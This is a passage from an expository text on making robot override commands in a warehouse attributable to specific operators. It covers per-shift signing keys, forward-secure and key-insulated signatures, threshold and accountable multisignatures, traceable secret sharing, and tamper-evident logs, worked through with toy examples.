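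The touch or PIN in the fourth step is meant to stop software from signing on its own. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2023), a specification from the main standards body for the web, lets websites identify users by key pairs. It makes the device that holds the keys responsible for ensuring that nothing happens without the user's consent. As *Exploring Webauthn Use Cases* (2022) explains, the token checks the PIN or fingerprint itself and sends the website only a true-or-false flag. A badly made token could send "true" without checking anything. Attestation, a cryptographic certificate showing who made the token, allows the warehouse to accept only models whose flags it has reason to trust. But even an accurate flag shows only that somebody touched the token or, if a PIN was required, that this person knew it.

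RCAN's *Key Lifecycle and Rotation*, part of a protocol specification for robots, limits a key to 365 days. Earlier drafts gave each operator a single key that never expired. To rotate, the owner publishes a new public key, starts signing with the new private key, waits for an overlap of one hour by default, and then retires the old key and announces the change. Other machines must refresh their stored list of keys within 60 seconds of the announcement. If the owner marks a key as revoked, receivers must reject it immediately.

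An hour of overlap may suit machines in the middle of long sessions, but a control room can manage with less. The override at 14:07 falls within the warehouse's 15-minute overlap, when Dana's key and Eli's both work. The record still shows which key signed, but the overlap gives Eli a chance to use Dana's token while it still works. The warehouse could reduce this risk by accepting outgoing keys after 14:00 only for remote stops. Eli's own key is valid by then, so nobody needs Dana's to lift a limit. Under this rule, the controller would have refused the override at 14:07.

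RCAN also requires a registry to keep old public keys, so that investigators can check old signatures and trace what someone did with a compromised key. A company could easily neglect this archive, because the robots run without it. But with one operator per shift, the warehouse issues 1,095 keys a year, and an investigator examining a command from 3 March needs the key issued for that shift. The investigator must also establish whether the key was valid when the operator gave the command, whereas a controller checks only whether a key is valid now.

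The procedure can also make access less reliable. If the office's server fails at 13:55, Eli starts his shift without a key. The wall button still works, but he can't lift a limit to free someone whom a robot has pinned. The office could keep a sealed spare token for emergencies and hold a review each time someone opens it. Srinivasan (2026), in *Operationalizing Key Management for Regulatory Compliance and Emergency Response*, argues that most large systems miss the reliability targets and lack the audit trails that regulators and incident responders require. This is a Google engineer's professional judgement rather than a measured failure rate. Still, a warehouse that changes keys three times a day should probably rehearse what to do when a change fails.

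### Checking out a shared password

Some older equipment allows only one account, so everyone shares a password. A company can still get some evidence of who used the equipment by keeping the password in a vault, a program that releases it to one person at a time. Dana signs in to the vault under her own name and checks the password out. When she returns it, the vault sets a new password on the equipment, which Eli then checks out.

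The equipment's log would then show that "operator" lifted the limit at 14:07, while the vault's log would show that Dana had the password from 05:55 to 14:10. The investigator has to match the two logs by time to identify who lifted the limit, so a clock that runs ten minutes fast could lead them to blame the wrong operator.

This is much better than a permanent shared password, because changing the password on return cuts off everyone who learned the old one, including anyone Dana told. In Zhao's example of an account without such a limit, a mail gateway shows four emails from an AI agent's account, the agent's log records three, and a person may also have used the account. The records don't establish who sent the fourth. If the firm had changed the password after each use and recorded who held it, it would at least have had a short list of suspects.

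A checked-out password is weaker than a per-shift key in several ways. Dana can read it out to Eli in seconds and still have it herself, whereas only one person can hold a token at a time. The vault's administrators may be able to see the password. The log entry carries no signature, so an outsider has to trust the equipment that recorded it. Changing the password doesn't necessarily end an open session, so Eli could go on working in Dana's. The handover also needs a gap between the two operators' access. If the vault lets both hold the password for fifteen minutes, the record can't show which of them acted during that time, which is when the limit was off.

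### How far one stolen key reaches

Key rotation limits the damage from a stolen key, but how much depends on how the new key is related to the old one.

The simplest method is to generate each shift's key independently. A thief who steals Dana's key for Monday can't use it to work out her key for Sunday or Tuesday. He can sign as Dana only for Monday's shift, as long as the token erases each private key after its shift and he can't collect the next key by posing as Dana.

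Independent keys need a new certificate for every shift. In 1999, Bellare and Miner, in *A forward-secure digital signature scheme*, described a scheme in which the public key stays the same for good while the private key changes at regular intervals. It rests on repeated squaring. In a toy version, the token starts from the secret 5. At each change it squares its secret, keeps the remainder after division by 33, and erases the old secret:

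5 → 25 → 31 → 4 → 16

Here 25, 31 and 4 are the secrets for three successive shifts, and 16 is the public key. A valid signature shows that the signer had a number that gives 16 when squared three times in the first shift, twice in the second or once in the third. Someone who steals 31 during the second shift can square it to get 4, the secret for the third. To sign for the first shift, the thief would need 25, a square root of 31 in this arithmetic. Trial and error will find it with numbers this small, but for a modulus of several hundred digits this is as hard as factoring the modulus. The token must therefore also erase the factors, here 3 and 11, once it has set up the key. Bellare and Miner proved their scheme secure assuming that factoring is hard and treating the hash function as perfectly random.

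This is forward security, which protects signatures made before the theft. The thief can still update the key just as Dana's token would, so he can sign for every later shift until someone revokes the key. A token needs no help to make these updates, so it can make them often. Libert, Quisquater and Yung discuss a version, first proposed by Boyen, Shacham, Shen and Waters, in which a password also protects the private key and the device can update the key while it is still encrypted. Dana would then enter her password only to sign, even if the key changed every five minutes.

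Dodis, Katz and colleagues (2002), in *Strong Key-Insulated Signature Schemes*, protect later periods as well, by dividing the work between two devices. The everyday device signs commands, and it is the one that thieves are likely to reach. The secure device, for example a smartcard that stays in a safe, holds a master secret and signs no commands. The public key again stays fixed. At the start of each period:

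1. The everyday device requests an update, and the owner proves to the secure device that the request is hers.
2. The secure device uses the master secret to compute a partial key for the new period.
3. The everyday device combines the partial key with its current key to get the new one.
4. It erases the current key and the partial key.

Dodis and colleagues call a scheme (*t*, *N*)-key-insulated if a thief who obtains the keys for up to *t* of its *N* periods still can't sign for any of the others. In their best versions *t* is *N* − 1, so with 90 shifts in a month, someone who stole 89 of the shift keys still couldn't sign for the remaining shift. Dodis and colleagues also consider a thief who has access to the everyday device during an update and sees the partial key. If the scheme has what they call secure key updates, the thief learns no more than he would from stealing the keys for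 the periods just before and after the update.

The scheme assumes that the secure device really is secure, that everybody agrees on the current period, and that a thief can't pass the check in the first step. If the everyday device stores the secret used for that check, a single theft lets the thief request every later key. Dodis and colleagues suggest getting the secret from the user each time, as a password or as a key derived from a biometric reading. Per-shift keys would have the same weakness if Eli could collect a token by showing a staff card that someone could copy.

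| Method | Thief can sign for earlier shifts | Thief can sign for later shifts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long-lived key | Yes | Yes, until revocation | Quick discovery of the theft |
| Independent shift keys | No | No | Erasing old keys and checking who collects new ones |
| Forward-secure key | No | Yes, until revocation | Erasing old keys |
| Key-insulated key | No | No | A second device and a check that the thief can't pass |

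In every row the thief can sign for the shift in which he steals the key.

The warehouse's independent keys closely resemble the simplest key-insulated scheme, in which a master key certifies a fresh key for each period. The security office acts as the secure device. The main difference is how much Dana has to trust it, since whoever controls the office's issuing key can certify a false key in her name. Dodis and colleagues call a scheme strong if the secure device can't sign for any period by itself, because each key also depends on something that only the user has. The warehouse could get similar protection by requiring Dana to sign each shift certificate with a long-term key that she uses for nothing else. A thief with both the office's key and her long-term key could still impersonate her, just as a thief with access to both devices can defeat the strong schemes.

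### A key stolen at noon

Suppose someone steals Dana's key at 12:00 and nobody misses it until 18:00, when the office revokes it. Shifts change at 14:00, and outgoing keys work for another fifteen minutes. With per-shift keys, the thief can give commands for 2 hours and 15 minutes, until 14:15. If Dana had one key for the whole year, the thief would have six hours.

The benefit depends on how long the theft goes unnoticed. If Dana had noticed the theft at 12:30, the thief would have had half an hour under either system. If nobody ever noticed, a shift key would work for at most 8 hours and 15 minutes, while a key with the 365-day maximum that RCAN allows could work for almost a year. Rotation also achieves nothing unless receivers stop accepting old keys. Their failure to do so was one of the things that went wrong in the case of the stolen Microsoft signing key.

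An end time stops new commands but does not prevent false records. At 20:00 the thief still has Dana's expired key, and he can use it to sign a message that gives the time as 13:30. The signature passes verification, and the certificate was valid at 13:30. No controller would act on the message, because it arrives hours late and lacks a fresh one-time number. But someone who can add entries to the log could insert it as a record of an override that Dana never gave. Dana could also commit the opposite fraud by publishing her expired key and then claiming that a genuine signature from 13:30 is a forgery, since by now anyone could have made it.

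Preventing both frauds requires an independent time-stamp on the entry. When a command arrives, the controller sends the hash of the signed command to a service that the warehouse doesn't run. The service adds the current time to the hash, signs the two together and returns the result. An investigator can then disregard any signature by Dana's shift key that has no time-stamp from before 14:15. The time-stamp shows that the signature existed by a certain time. The controller's one-time number shows that the signature was made after the controller sent that number, provided nobody could predict it. Together they can narrow the time of signing to a few seconds. A checkpoint of the whole log, kept by an outsider, can also show that a signature existed by a certain time, but less precisely. These measures don't expose what the thief signed between 12:00 and 14:15, because those signatures have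 accurate time-stamps.

Forward-secure keys partly protect against backdating without an outside service. If the key changes once per shift, someone who steals it at noon can still sign for 06:30 that morning. If it changes every five minutes, the thief can backdate by five minutes at most. Even Dana can't sign for a period that has ended, provided her device erased the old key.

Key-insulated schemes can be worse at preventing backdating. All the schemes that Dodis and colleagues present let the user get the key for an earlier period from the secure device. They regard this as an advantage, because an honest user may need to sign a document for a past date. In a record of overrides, it would let Dana produce a signature for last Tuesday whenever she wanted. They also define a weaker scheme that only moves forward one period at a time, which would suit the warehouse better.

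### How much sharing weakens a signature

The strength of a signature as evidence about Dana depends mainly on how freely the operators use each other's keys. The following figures are illustrative. Before looking at the log, an investigator thinks that Dana and Eli are equally likely to have lifted the limit. If Dana did it, there is a 98 per cent chance that she used her own key. If Eli did it, there is a 10 per cent chance that he used Dana's, because she sometimes leaves her token in the console. Once the investigator sees a signature by Dana's key, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that Dana acted:

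0.98 / (0.98 + 0.10) = 0.91

If Eli would use Dana's key half the time, the probability that it was Dana falls to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50) = 0.66. To be 99 per cent sure it was Dana, an investigator would need Eli's chance of using Dana's key to be about 1 per cent or less.

Dana's key is weaker evidence that Dana acted when more people work in the control room, even if none of them is especially careless. If six operators, including Dana, are equally likely to have acted, and each of the other five has a 10 per cent chance of using Dana's key, the probability that Dana acted is 66 per cent, the same as with one colleague who borrows the key half the time.

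Other evidence can change this probability substantially. Suppose the control room's camera recorded a blurred image of someone at the console, and that image is three times as likely if the person is Eli as if it is Dana. The probability that Dana acted then falls from 91 to 77 per cent at the lower rate of sharing, and from 66 to 40 per cent at the higher one. At the higher rate, the investigator should think that Eli probably did it, even though the signature is Dana's and is valid.

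Investigators need the rate of sharing for the kind of command in question. Eli may use Dana's token for one routine command in ten, but he has an obvious reason to prefer it to his own for a command that could get him fired. Surveys of how often staff share credentials in everyday work could therefore understate sharing for the commands that investigators care about most.

### Making a loan costly, and getting round the cost

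Designers have tried to reduce sharing by attaching something valuable to the key. Cryptocurrency does this too, although nobody planned it as a defence against sharing. The private key controls the money in an account, so a person who gives it away can lose everything in the account. Dodis and colleagues mention a more deliberate version in schemes that let a user delegate her signing key, for instance for a single day. Her master key remains safe if she hands over a few of these daily keys, but if she hands over too many, the borrower can work out the master key.

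The warehouse could do something similar by making Dana's token also open her locker and pay for her lunch. I doubt such measures would prevent much lending among colleagues.

They tend to trust one another, and Eli can do little harm to Dana's lunch account in the two minutes he has her token. The penalty also falls on people who did nothing wrong but had their tokens stolen.

A more direct measure is to bind the key to Dana's body with a fingerprint reader on the token, so that she can't simply tell Eli a PIN. But the controller still receives only "true", with no indication of whose finger it was. If Dana can register her own fingerprint, she can probably register Eli's too, so the security office should register the prints itself and prevent later additions. Dana can still press her finger to the reader because Eli asks her to, but then the record at least correctly shows that she approved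 the command, even if the idea was his.

A valuable key deters lending only if the borrower gets the whole key. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, built a cryptocurrency wallet that avoids this. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that outsiders can neither read nor tamper with. The wallet generates the private key there, and nobody ever sees it, including the owner. To get a signature, a person sends the wallet a message, and the wallet applies a policy:

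Γ(*P*, *m*, st) → {0, 1}

Here *P* is the person, *m* the message and st the current state of affairs, such as what the wallet has signed before. The wallet signs if the result is 1 and refuses if it is 0. An owner can use such a policy to rent out her key for one purpose, and the policy can bar her from using the key during the rental. The signatures look like any others, and the blockchain (the public ledger of transactions) does not directly show that the key has several users. Austgen and colleagues demonstrated this with a working system for buying votes.

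If Dana's signing key were in such a wallet, she could let Eli sign commands for robot 2 between 14:00 and 14:30 and nothing else. He could not spend her money or keep the key, so she would have little reason to refuse. The log would show his commands with a valid signature by Dana.

Kelkar and colleagues had already introduced a possible countermeasure to such wallets, called proofs of complete knowledge, which are meant to show that one person has the whole key and can use it without restrictions. D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak (2026) explain in *SPoCK* that an ordinary proof that someone "knows" a secret isn't enough, because several people who each hold a piece of the secret can compute the proof together, and trusted hardware can compute it while keeping the secret hidden. Proofs of complete knowledge require an enormous number of hash computations, on the assumption that trusted hardware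 or joint computation can handle only a fraction of them. Someone must then do the rest in the open, and the inputs to those computations are enough to reveal the secret.

The original designs need so many hashes that their inventors suggested running them on outdated Bitcoin mining machines. D'Antona and colleagues make the prover compute the hashes one after another. This especially slows joint computation, so the proofs can use far fewer hashes. They say this could make the proofs feasible on standard hardware, and they propose a memory-intensive variant that protects better against trusted hardware. Dziembowski and Faust (2023) apply a related idea to secrets split among a group. If the members collude to reconstruct the secret, one of them learns all of it, so the others have reason to be wary of colluding.

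*DAO Decentralization* (2023) describes how a service could use such proofs to keep out keys like those in the wallet, by requiring one for every public key used to request access. A proof shows that the private key has been, or could have been, fully visible to an eavesdropper. This requirement is awkward for the warehouse because a good hardware token is designed to keep the key hidden from everyone. A proof that Dana has the whole key also doesn't show that Eli lacks a copy, only that she could have given him one, at whatever risk to herself.

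Attestation suits a workplace better. The security office issues the tokens, so it can refuse to certify any key that an approved token didn't generate. This excludes keys in a wallet Dana chooses herself, but she can still give the token to someone else.

A control room that can't avoid a shared key could use the wallet's design to improve its records. In the specification by Austgen and colleagues, the wallet authenticates the person behind each request and stores that person's identity with each message it signs. If such a wallet held the control room's shared key, and the warehouse arranged for investigators to read that internal record, they could tell Dana's requests from Eli's. But Austgen and colleagues note that a user can lend out her access to the wallet by putting the key she logs in with into a second wallet. Dana could do the same, or just let Eli use her login.

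## Commands that need several people

A lent or stolen key does less harm if a command needs more than one key. The warehouse could require any three of five authorised people to approve each override, so that neither a careless operator nor a thief with one token could lift a robot's limit alone. Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* describes the same choice for a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all of them to cooperate on every cheque is safe but inconvenient. The standard compromise is to require at least three signatures per cheque.

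A three-of-five rule also lets the company lose two of a key's five pieces and still sign with the other three, while a thief who gets only two pieces can't reconstruct the key.

### How three of five can share one key

Suppose the five holders are Dana, Eli, Farah, Goran and Hugo, and the key to be shared is 7. A dealer, the person or machine that splits the key, picks two random numbers, in this case both 1, and uses them to define a curve:

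7 + 1*x* + 1*x*²

Each holder's share is the remainder when the value at one position, from *x* = 1 for Dana to *x* = 5 for Hugo, is divided by 11. The shares are 9 for Dana, 2 for Eli, 8 for Farah, 5 for Goran and 4 for Hugo.

Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work back to its value at *x* = 0, which is the key. The multipliers in the sum depend only on the holders' positions:

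Dana, Eli and Farah: 3 × 9 − 3 × 2 + 8 = 29, remainder 7

Farah, Goran and Hugo: 10 × 8 − 15 × 5 + 6 × 4 = 29, remainder 7

Two holders learn nothing, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through their two points.

Whoever does this sum learns the whole key and can sign alone from then on. A threshold signature avoids this problem because each holder signs with their own share, and a combiner merges the partial signatures without seeing the key. In a toy version, each holder multiplies their share by 14, the hash of "override robot 2 at 14:07". Dana, Eli and Farah get the remainders 5, 6 and 2. Farah, Goran and Hugo get 2, 4 and 1. With the same multipliers as before, both groups end up with the signature 10, which is also the remainder of the key times the hash, 7 × 14. Anyone who knows the hash could work out the key from this signature, so real schemes use harder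 arithmetic. *RFC 9591* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies a current protocol of this type, called FROST, in which the holders sign in two rounds.

### Why the signature names nobody

Three people can be chosen from five in ten ways, and all ten groups produce a signature that verifies under the same public key. Micali, Ohta and Reyzin (2001), in *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures*, explain that once a group has combined its points on the curve, no one can tell which points it used. Poelstra (2015), in *Efficient Accountable Multisignatures*, adds that for a common type of signature, an outsider can't tell that more than one person signed.

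Each of the five holders belongs to six of the ten groups. An investigator who thought all ten equally likely would give Dana a 60 per cent chance of having taken part, and the signature would not change that estimate. Micali and colleagues warn that such anonymity may encourage cheating, for example by senior officers who can enrich themselves by signing away a company's assets.

Adding a list of the signers' names to the message doesn't reliably identify them, because the signers can write a false list. For example, Dana, Eli and Farah could sign but list Farah, Goran and Hugo. Any two groups of three out of five people share at least one member, so at least one name on the list must be genuine, but the signature doesn't show which.

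### Four ways to keep a record of the signers

The simplest method is for each person to sign separately with their own key. The controller accepts the command if it carries valid signatures from three people on its list. It can also require a specific combination, such as one supervisor and any two operators. Boneh and Komlo (2022), in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, note that Bitcoin users widely rely on this method. The signatures take up more space as the number of signers grows, but three signatures of 64 bytes each, a common size, take only 192 bytes.

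Each person should sign the list of co-signers along with the command. Otherwise, whoever collects the signatures can protect a friend by leaving hers out. Micali and colleagues describe someone who wants a document approved without taking responsibility for it. She could send her signature to a clerk, who includes it only if there are too few others. If everyone signs the list, the clerk can't remove her without invalidating the remaining signatures.

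Micali and colleagues invented accountable-subgroup multisignatures, which record the same information in less space. All potential signers create their keys together in a one-time procedure. To approve a command, the chosen subgroup exchanges three rounds of messages and jointly signs the command and the list of its members. The result is as long as one ordinary signature, however many people signed, and takes only slightly longer to check. Anyone with the public keys can verify who signed. However, all members of the subgroup must be online together, and if one drops out midway, the others have to start again with a different subgroup.

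Some earlier compact schemes failed because a dishonest member could choose his key after seeing everyone else's. As a simplified example, suppose the group's public key is the sum of its members' public keys. Dana publishes 4. Eli holds the secret key for the public key 6, so he publishes 2 to bring the sum to 6. He can then sign alone for both of them. Micali and colleagues prove their scheme secure even against an adversary who interferes while the members create their keys. Their proof makes the standard assumption that the underlying arithmetic problem is hard to solve, and it treats the hash function as ideal.

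Sometimes the company may want to keep the names from outsiders without losing them. The threshold signatures of Boneh and Komlo hide the signers from everyone except a tracer, who holds a secret tracing key. In the general version:

1. Three holders each send a partial signature to the combiner.
2. The combiner merges them into a signature that identifies the three, and encrypts it for the tracer.
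3. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted signature is valid without revealing it, and signs the result.
4. The robot's controller checks the proof and the combiner's signature, and accepts the command.
5. After an accident, the tracer decrypts the signature and reads off the three signers.

This also hides how many people must sign, so a thief doesn't learn how many keys to steal. The general version is slow, but Boneh and Komlo give more efficient versions. In one of these, a signature for five potential signers contains 24 numbers, or about 768 bytes if each number takes 32. That is four times the size of three separate signatures, but still very little data for a warehouse.

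With Boneh and Komlo's scheme, every valid signature can be traced, and the tracing key can stay in a safe until someone needs it. They reject the alternative of having the combiner keep a list of who signed what, because dishonest signers could persuade the combiner to omit an entry or delete it later.

They also show that a thief who has both the tracing key and the combiner's key can't frame a holder whose own key is safe. However, their definition still allows the trace to name anyone who has ever signed an identical message. If Goran approved "override robot 2" last week, the definition doesn't protect him from being named for the same command today. Including a one-time number in every command removes this risk.

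The tracer remains a weak point because it can refuse to answer, or look up names when nothing has gone wrong. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* criticises the original design for leaving tracing unrestrained, and adds witnesses. Boneh and Komlo mention another option, splitting the tracing key among several parties. The warehouse could give one piece each to the company, the union and the insurer, and require any two of them to agree to a trace. The tracer should also have to show the decrypted signature, so a court can check it instead of taking the tracer's word.

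Group signatures, which Chaum and van Heyst proposed in 1991, let any one member sign for the whole group without revealing to outsiders which member signed. In a dispute, a group manager can open the signature and identify the signer. Group signatures don't by themselves enforce a two-person rule, but Camenisch's *Efficient and Generalized Group Signatures* extends them so that defined coalitions of members can sign together. Micali and colleagues object that members could escape accountability by getting rid of the manager, for example by destroying its computer.

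| Method | Who can identify the signers | What it would take to frame someone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold signature | Nobody, from the signature alone | A false list of names |
| Separate signatures | Anyone with the public keys | The victim's private key or a false certificate |
| Accountable-subgroup multisignature | Anyone with the public keys | The victim's private key or a false certificate |
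| Boneh and Komlo's scheme | The tracer, and the combiner when it assembles the signature | The victim's private key |
| Group signature | The group manager | The victim's private key, which the manager may have if it issued the keys |

Boneh and Komlo's scheme has the same danger if one machine generates everybody's keys and keeps copies, though they say the holders can generate the keys jointly instead. Separate signatures seem the best choice for a control room with five operators and no need for secrecy. They need no combiner or tracer, they work with per-shift keys, and the space the other schemes save hardly matters here.

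### Finding the person who leaked a share

A holder may also sell a key or share, or let someone copy it. If each holder has a separate key, anything the buyer signs carries the seller's name, but a signature made with shares of one key doesn't identify any holder.

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, by Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, describes a buyer who offers $100 for each share and promises sellers that nobody will be able to prove anything against them. With Shamir's method the promise holds, because a seller can say that the leak came from the dealer, who knows every share, or from other holders, any three of whom can compute everyone else's share. In the toy version, Farah, Goran and Hugo can compute Eli's share as 3 × 8 − 3 × 5 + 4 = 13, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 11, and sell it as his.

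Traceable secret sharing is meant to produce evidence that a judge can accept. In the first scheme, each share has a part that only its holder knows, so a dishonest dealer can't fake evidence against an honest holder. Another part contains a secret that only the dealer knows, which helps the dealer trace a leak. The buyer's reconstruction box is the program that turns the leaked shares back into the key. An investigator who obtains both the box and the leaked shares can test the box on altered inputs, with a fair chance of identifying one of the sellers.

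The guarantee covers only thresholds of four or more, so it wouldn't apply to a three-of-five rule. It also doesn't cover sellers who run a joint computation with the buyer instead of handing anything over. Goyal and colleagues describe tracing as a deterrent that falls short of "foolproof security".

Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications*, point out that the shares in that first scheme grow with the square of the key's size. They credit Boneh, Partap and Rotem with reducing the shares to twice the key's size in 2024. But both designs assume a box that answers more than one query, and a seller could build one that destroys itself after a single use. Baghery and colleagues instead tie each share cryptographically to its holder and require proof of that link whenever someone uses the share. This works only if the buyer has to use the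 shares in a system that checks the proof, because a buyer who just wants to reconstruct the key has no reason to check it.

Letting everyone verify shares creates another problem, which Luong, Park and colleagues (2025) call the "Provenance Paradox" in *TSS-PV*. Investigators often trace a box by feeding it dummy shares, but a box that can verify shares can detect and reject the dummies. In *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) show that it is easy to build boxes that defeat the tracing guarantees of all previous work. They offer stronger definitions and new schemes that meet them. Because the older guarantees failed so recently, a warehouse shouldn't rely on tracing when it could give each operator a separate key.

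### What a second or third signature costs

The more people a command needs, the likelier it is that too few of them can be reached. If each holder is reachable with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of reaching at least *k* out of *n* is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), for *i* from *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. With *p* = 0.9, a three-of-five rule gives 0.07290 + 0.32805 + 0.59049 = 0.99144.

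The same formula gives the probability that a thief has enough keys to give the command. For illustration, the last column below assumes that the thief has a 1 per cent chance of holding each key, independently of the others.

| Rule | Probability of reaching enough holders | Probability that a thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| One of five | 0.99999 | 0.049 |
| Three of five | 0.991 | 0.00001 |
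| Two of two | 0.81 | 0.0001 |

On these numbers, three-of-five approval is better than two-of-two in both respects, and it is even available more often than a single operator. A company that wants two-person approval should therefore let any two or three people from a larger pool approve, rather than naming two particular people.

The table also supports requiring several people for an override but only one for a stop. Suppose the warehouse needs each kind of command 100 times a year. Under a three-of-five rule, each kind would fail a little less than once a year. That may be tolerable for an override, which can usually wait, but not for a stop. If any one of the five people can stop the robots, a stop would fail about once in a thousand years. A thief would be about 5,000 times as likely to have enough keys as under the three-of-five rule, but could use them only to stop the robots.

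These figures hold only if the holders' absences are unrelated, which is unrealistic. A fire alarm or a network failure could make all five unreachable at once. If that happens 1 per cent of the time, a stop fails in 1.0 per cent of cases when one person is enough and in 1.8 per cent when it takes three. The one-person rule is still better, but by a factor of less than two instead of more than 800. Speed is the stronger argument for it, because the first person to see the danger can press the button immediately, while a three-person stop has to wait for the slowest of the three.

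HashiCorp's *Key Rotation* explains that Vault, the company's program for storing passwords and keys, starts sealed, with its data locked, and by default needs any three of five key shares to open. Replacing the master key also takes three shares, so that one malicious operator can't do it alone. But according to HashiCorp, a single operator with full privileges can seal Vault again, for example after detecting an intruder. Kang and colleagues propose the same division for AI agents that defend computer networks. They would require dual approval for the most consequential actions but provide at least two independent channels through which one qualified operator can halt the agent.

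Vault also shows why people abandon such rules. Each restart seals it, so someone has to gather three shares again, and HashiCorp says most users will have a better experience with automatic unsealing. A contributor to *Pros and cons for automated vault unseal*, a mailing-list discussion, says that a company that gives every operator all the keys might as well set the threshold to one. Someone who checked only the settings would still see a three-of-five rule.

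Urgent overrides need an exception to the general rule. If a robot has pinned a worker and only Dana and Eli can approve lifting its force limit, requiring both approvals would leave the worker pinned about one time in five. The warehouse should treat this as emergency access and collect the second signature afterwards. The log should record that signature as a review, with its true time, so that nobody mistakes it for prior approval.

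### Two signatures and one judgement

Two valid signatures on an override show that two keys were used, but not that two people used them. Even if two people signed, only one may have thought about the decision, while the other signed on request without checking it. Or both may have looked carefully at a console that displayed the wrong robot. Two dishonest people can also agree to lift the limit. No signature scheme can prevent that, though separate signatures would at least identify them both.

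The value of a second signature depends on how often the second person checks the request before signing. Suppose Eli is the second signer and catches nine out of ten bad requests when he examines them. If he examines every request, 10 per cent of the bad ones get through. If he examines only one in five and signs the rest unchecked, 82 per cent get through. His approvals look the same in the log whether or not he examined the request.

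Routine co-signing could even be worse than a single signature. Dana may take less care because she expects Eli to catch her mistakes, while Eli assumes that she has already checked. If both sign 40 overrides a shift and almost all of them are harmless, neither has much reason to look closely at the next one. So the warehouse should probably require a second person only for the few overrides that could seriously injure someone.

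The approval screen can make the second judgement more independent. It could show Eli a live camera view of the aisle instead of Dana's description, and require him to type the robot's number himself instead of clicking to accept hers. If he is on call at home, he needs the camera view even more, because he can't look through the control room window. The company should also make it easy to refuse, since a junior operator may find it hard to say no to a supervisor.

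The log can provide some evidence of whether Eli checks requests before approving them. It should record when he received each request, what his screen displayed, when he answered and which requests he refused. An approval two seconds after a long request arrived suggests that he didn't read it, but a slow answer doesn't show that he did, since he may have been doing something else. A better test is to send him an occasional request that is plainly wrong, on a system that can't pass it to a real robot. If Eli approves most of those, his signature on the real ones is little evidence that a second person thought the override was safe.

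## What a tamper-evident log proves and what it cannot

A record of which requests Eli refused, and how quickly he answered the others, helps an investigator only if nobody has rewritten it since. A tamper-evident log lets others detect rewriting but doesn't prevent it. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, pointed out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion takes write-once media or a paper printout. (Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker through American computer networks in the 1980s, attached a printer to a computer for this purpose.)

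An intruder who takes over the console for an hour is much easier to catch rewriting the log than a company that has controlled it since its first entry.

### Chaining the entries together

Suppose the warehouse's log has five entries around the time of the accident, with Dana as operator 4 and Eli as operator 6. A hash chain gives each entry a chain value that depends on the entry and the chain value before it. In a toy version, the hash of an entry is again the sum of its digits. To get the entry's chain value, we multiply the previous chain value by three, add the entry's hash, and keep only the last two digits of the result.

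| Entry | Hash | Chain value | Chain value if someone changes the 14:07 entry to operator 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:52, robot 5 stopped, operator 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 14:02, operator 6 signs in | 13 | 73 | 73 |
| 14:07, robot 2 limit lifted, operator 4 | 18 | 37 | 39 |
| 14:08, robot 2 hits worker | 15 | 26 | 32 |
| 14:10, robot 2 stopped, operator 6 | 14 | 92 | 10 |

Someone who wants to blame Eli changes operator 4 to operator 6 in the 14:07 entry. The entry's hash rises from 18 to 20, so its chain value should now be 39, but the log still has 37. If the forger corrects that value too, the 14:08 chain value is wrong, because 3 × 39 + 15 ends in 32 and the log has 26. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every chain value from the 14:07 entry to the end of the log.

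The log keeper can easily rebuild the chain after changing an entry, because computing a hash requires no secret, and the rebuilt chain is as valid as the original. A hash chain alone reveals tampering only if the forger is careless or can't access the later entries. Someone who wrote down the final value, 92, before the change would notice that it is now 10. The last entry is the easiest to change, since no later entry depends on it. The keeper can also cut off the last three entries, which leaves a valid chain ending in 73.

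### Keys that the machine erases

To defend against intruders, the machine can attach a message authentication code to each entry and then destroy the key that made it. Bellare and Yee (2001), who had first set out the idea in a technical report in 1997, derive a new key for each period. Schneier and Kelsey change the key after every entry. Without the encryption, which matters only for privacy, their method comes down to three formulas:

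Yᵢ = hash(Yᵢ₋₁, Lᵢ)

Zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, Yᵢ)

Aᵢ₊₁ = hash(Aᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the entry, Yᵢ its chain value, Aᵢ the current key and Zᵢ the message authentication code. After writing each entry, the machine computes the next key and erases the current one. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy of the starting key, so it can recalculate every later key and check every code.

Suppose an intruder takes over the console at 14:30, after the five entries in the table. The only key he finds is A₆. To change the 14:07 entry, he would need new codes for that entry and the two after it, which require the keys A₃, A₄ and A₅. The machine has erased these keys, and nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards to recover them.

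The method can't protect entries that the machine writes after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what it writes. If he breaks in before the machine has erased the current key, he can also change the entry it has just written. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list exchange in which Kelsey himself says that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

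That condition is a serious weakness if the warehouse company is the suspect, because it could copy the starting key before the log begins and rewrite any entry months later. The codes also rely on a shared secret, so anyone who can check them, such as the trusted machine, can forge them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) avoids this second problem by letting the public check entries without being able to make them. But a company that secretly keeps its old signing keys can still rewrite its log.

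Schneier and Kelsey say their method is worthwhile only where the machine lacks a reliable connection for sending each entry to the trusted machine immediately. The control room probably has such a connection, so sending out copies would be simpler and safer there. Evolving keys suit the robots better, because a robot can lose its connection behind a steel rack and may have to store its own log for a while.

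### Cutting off the end

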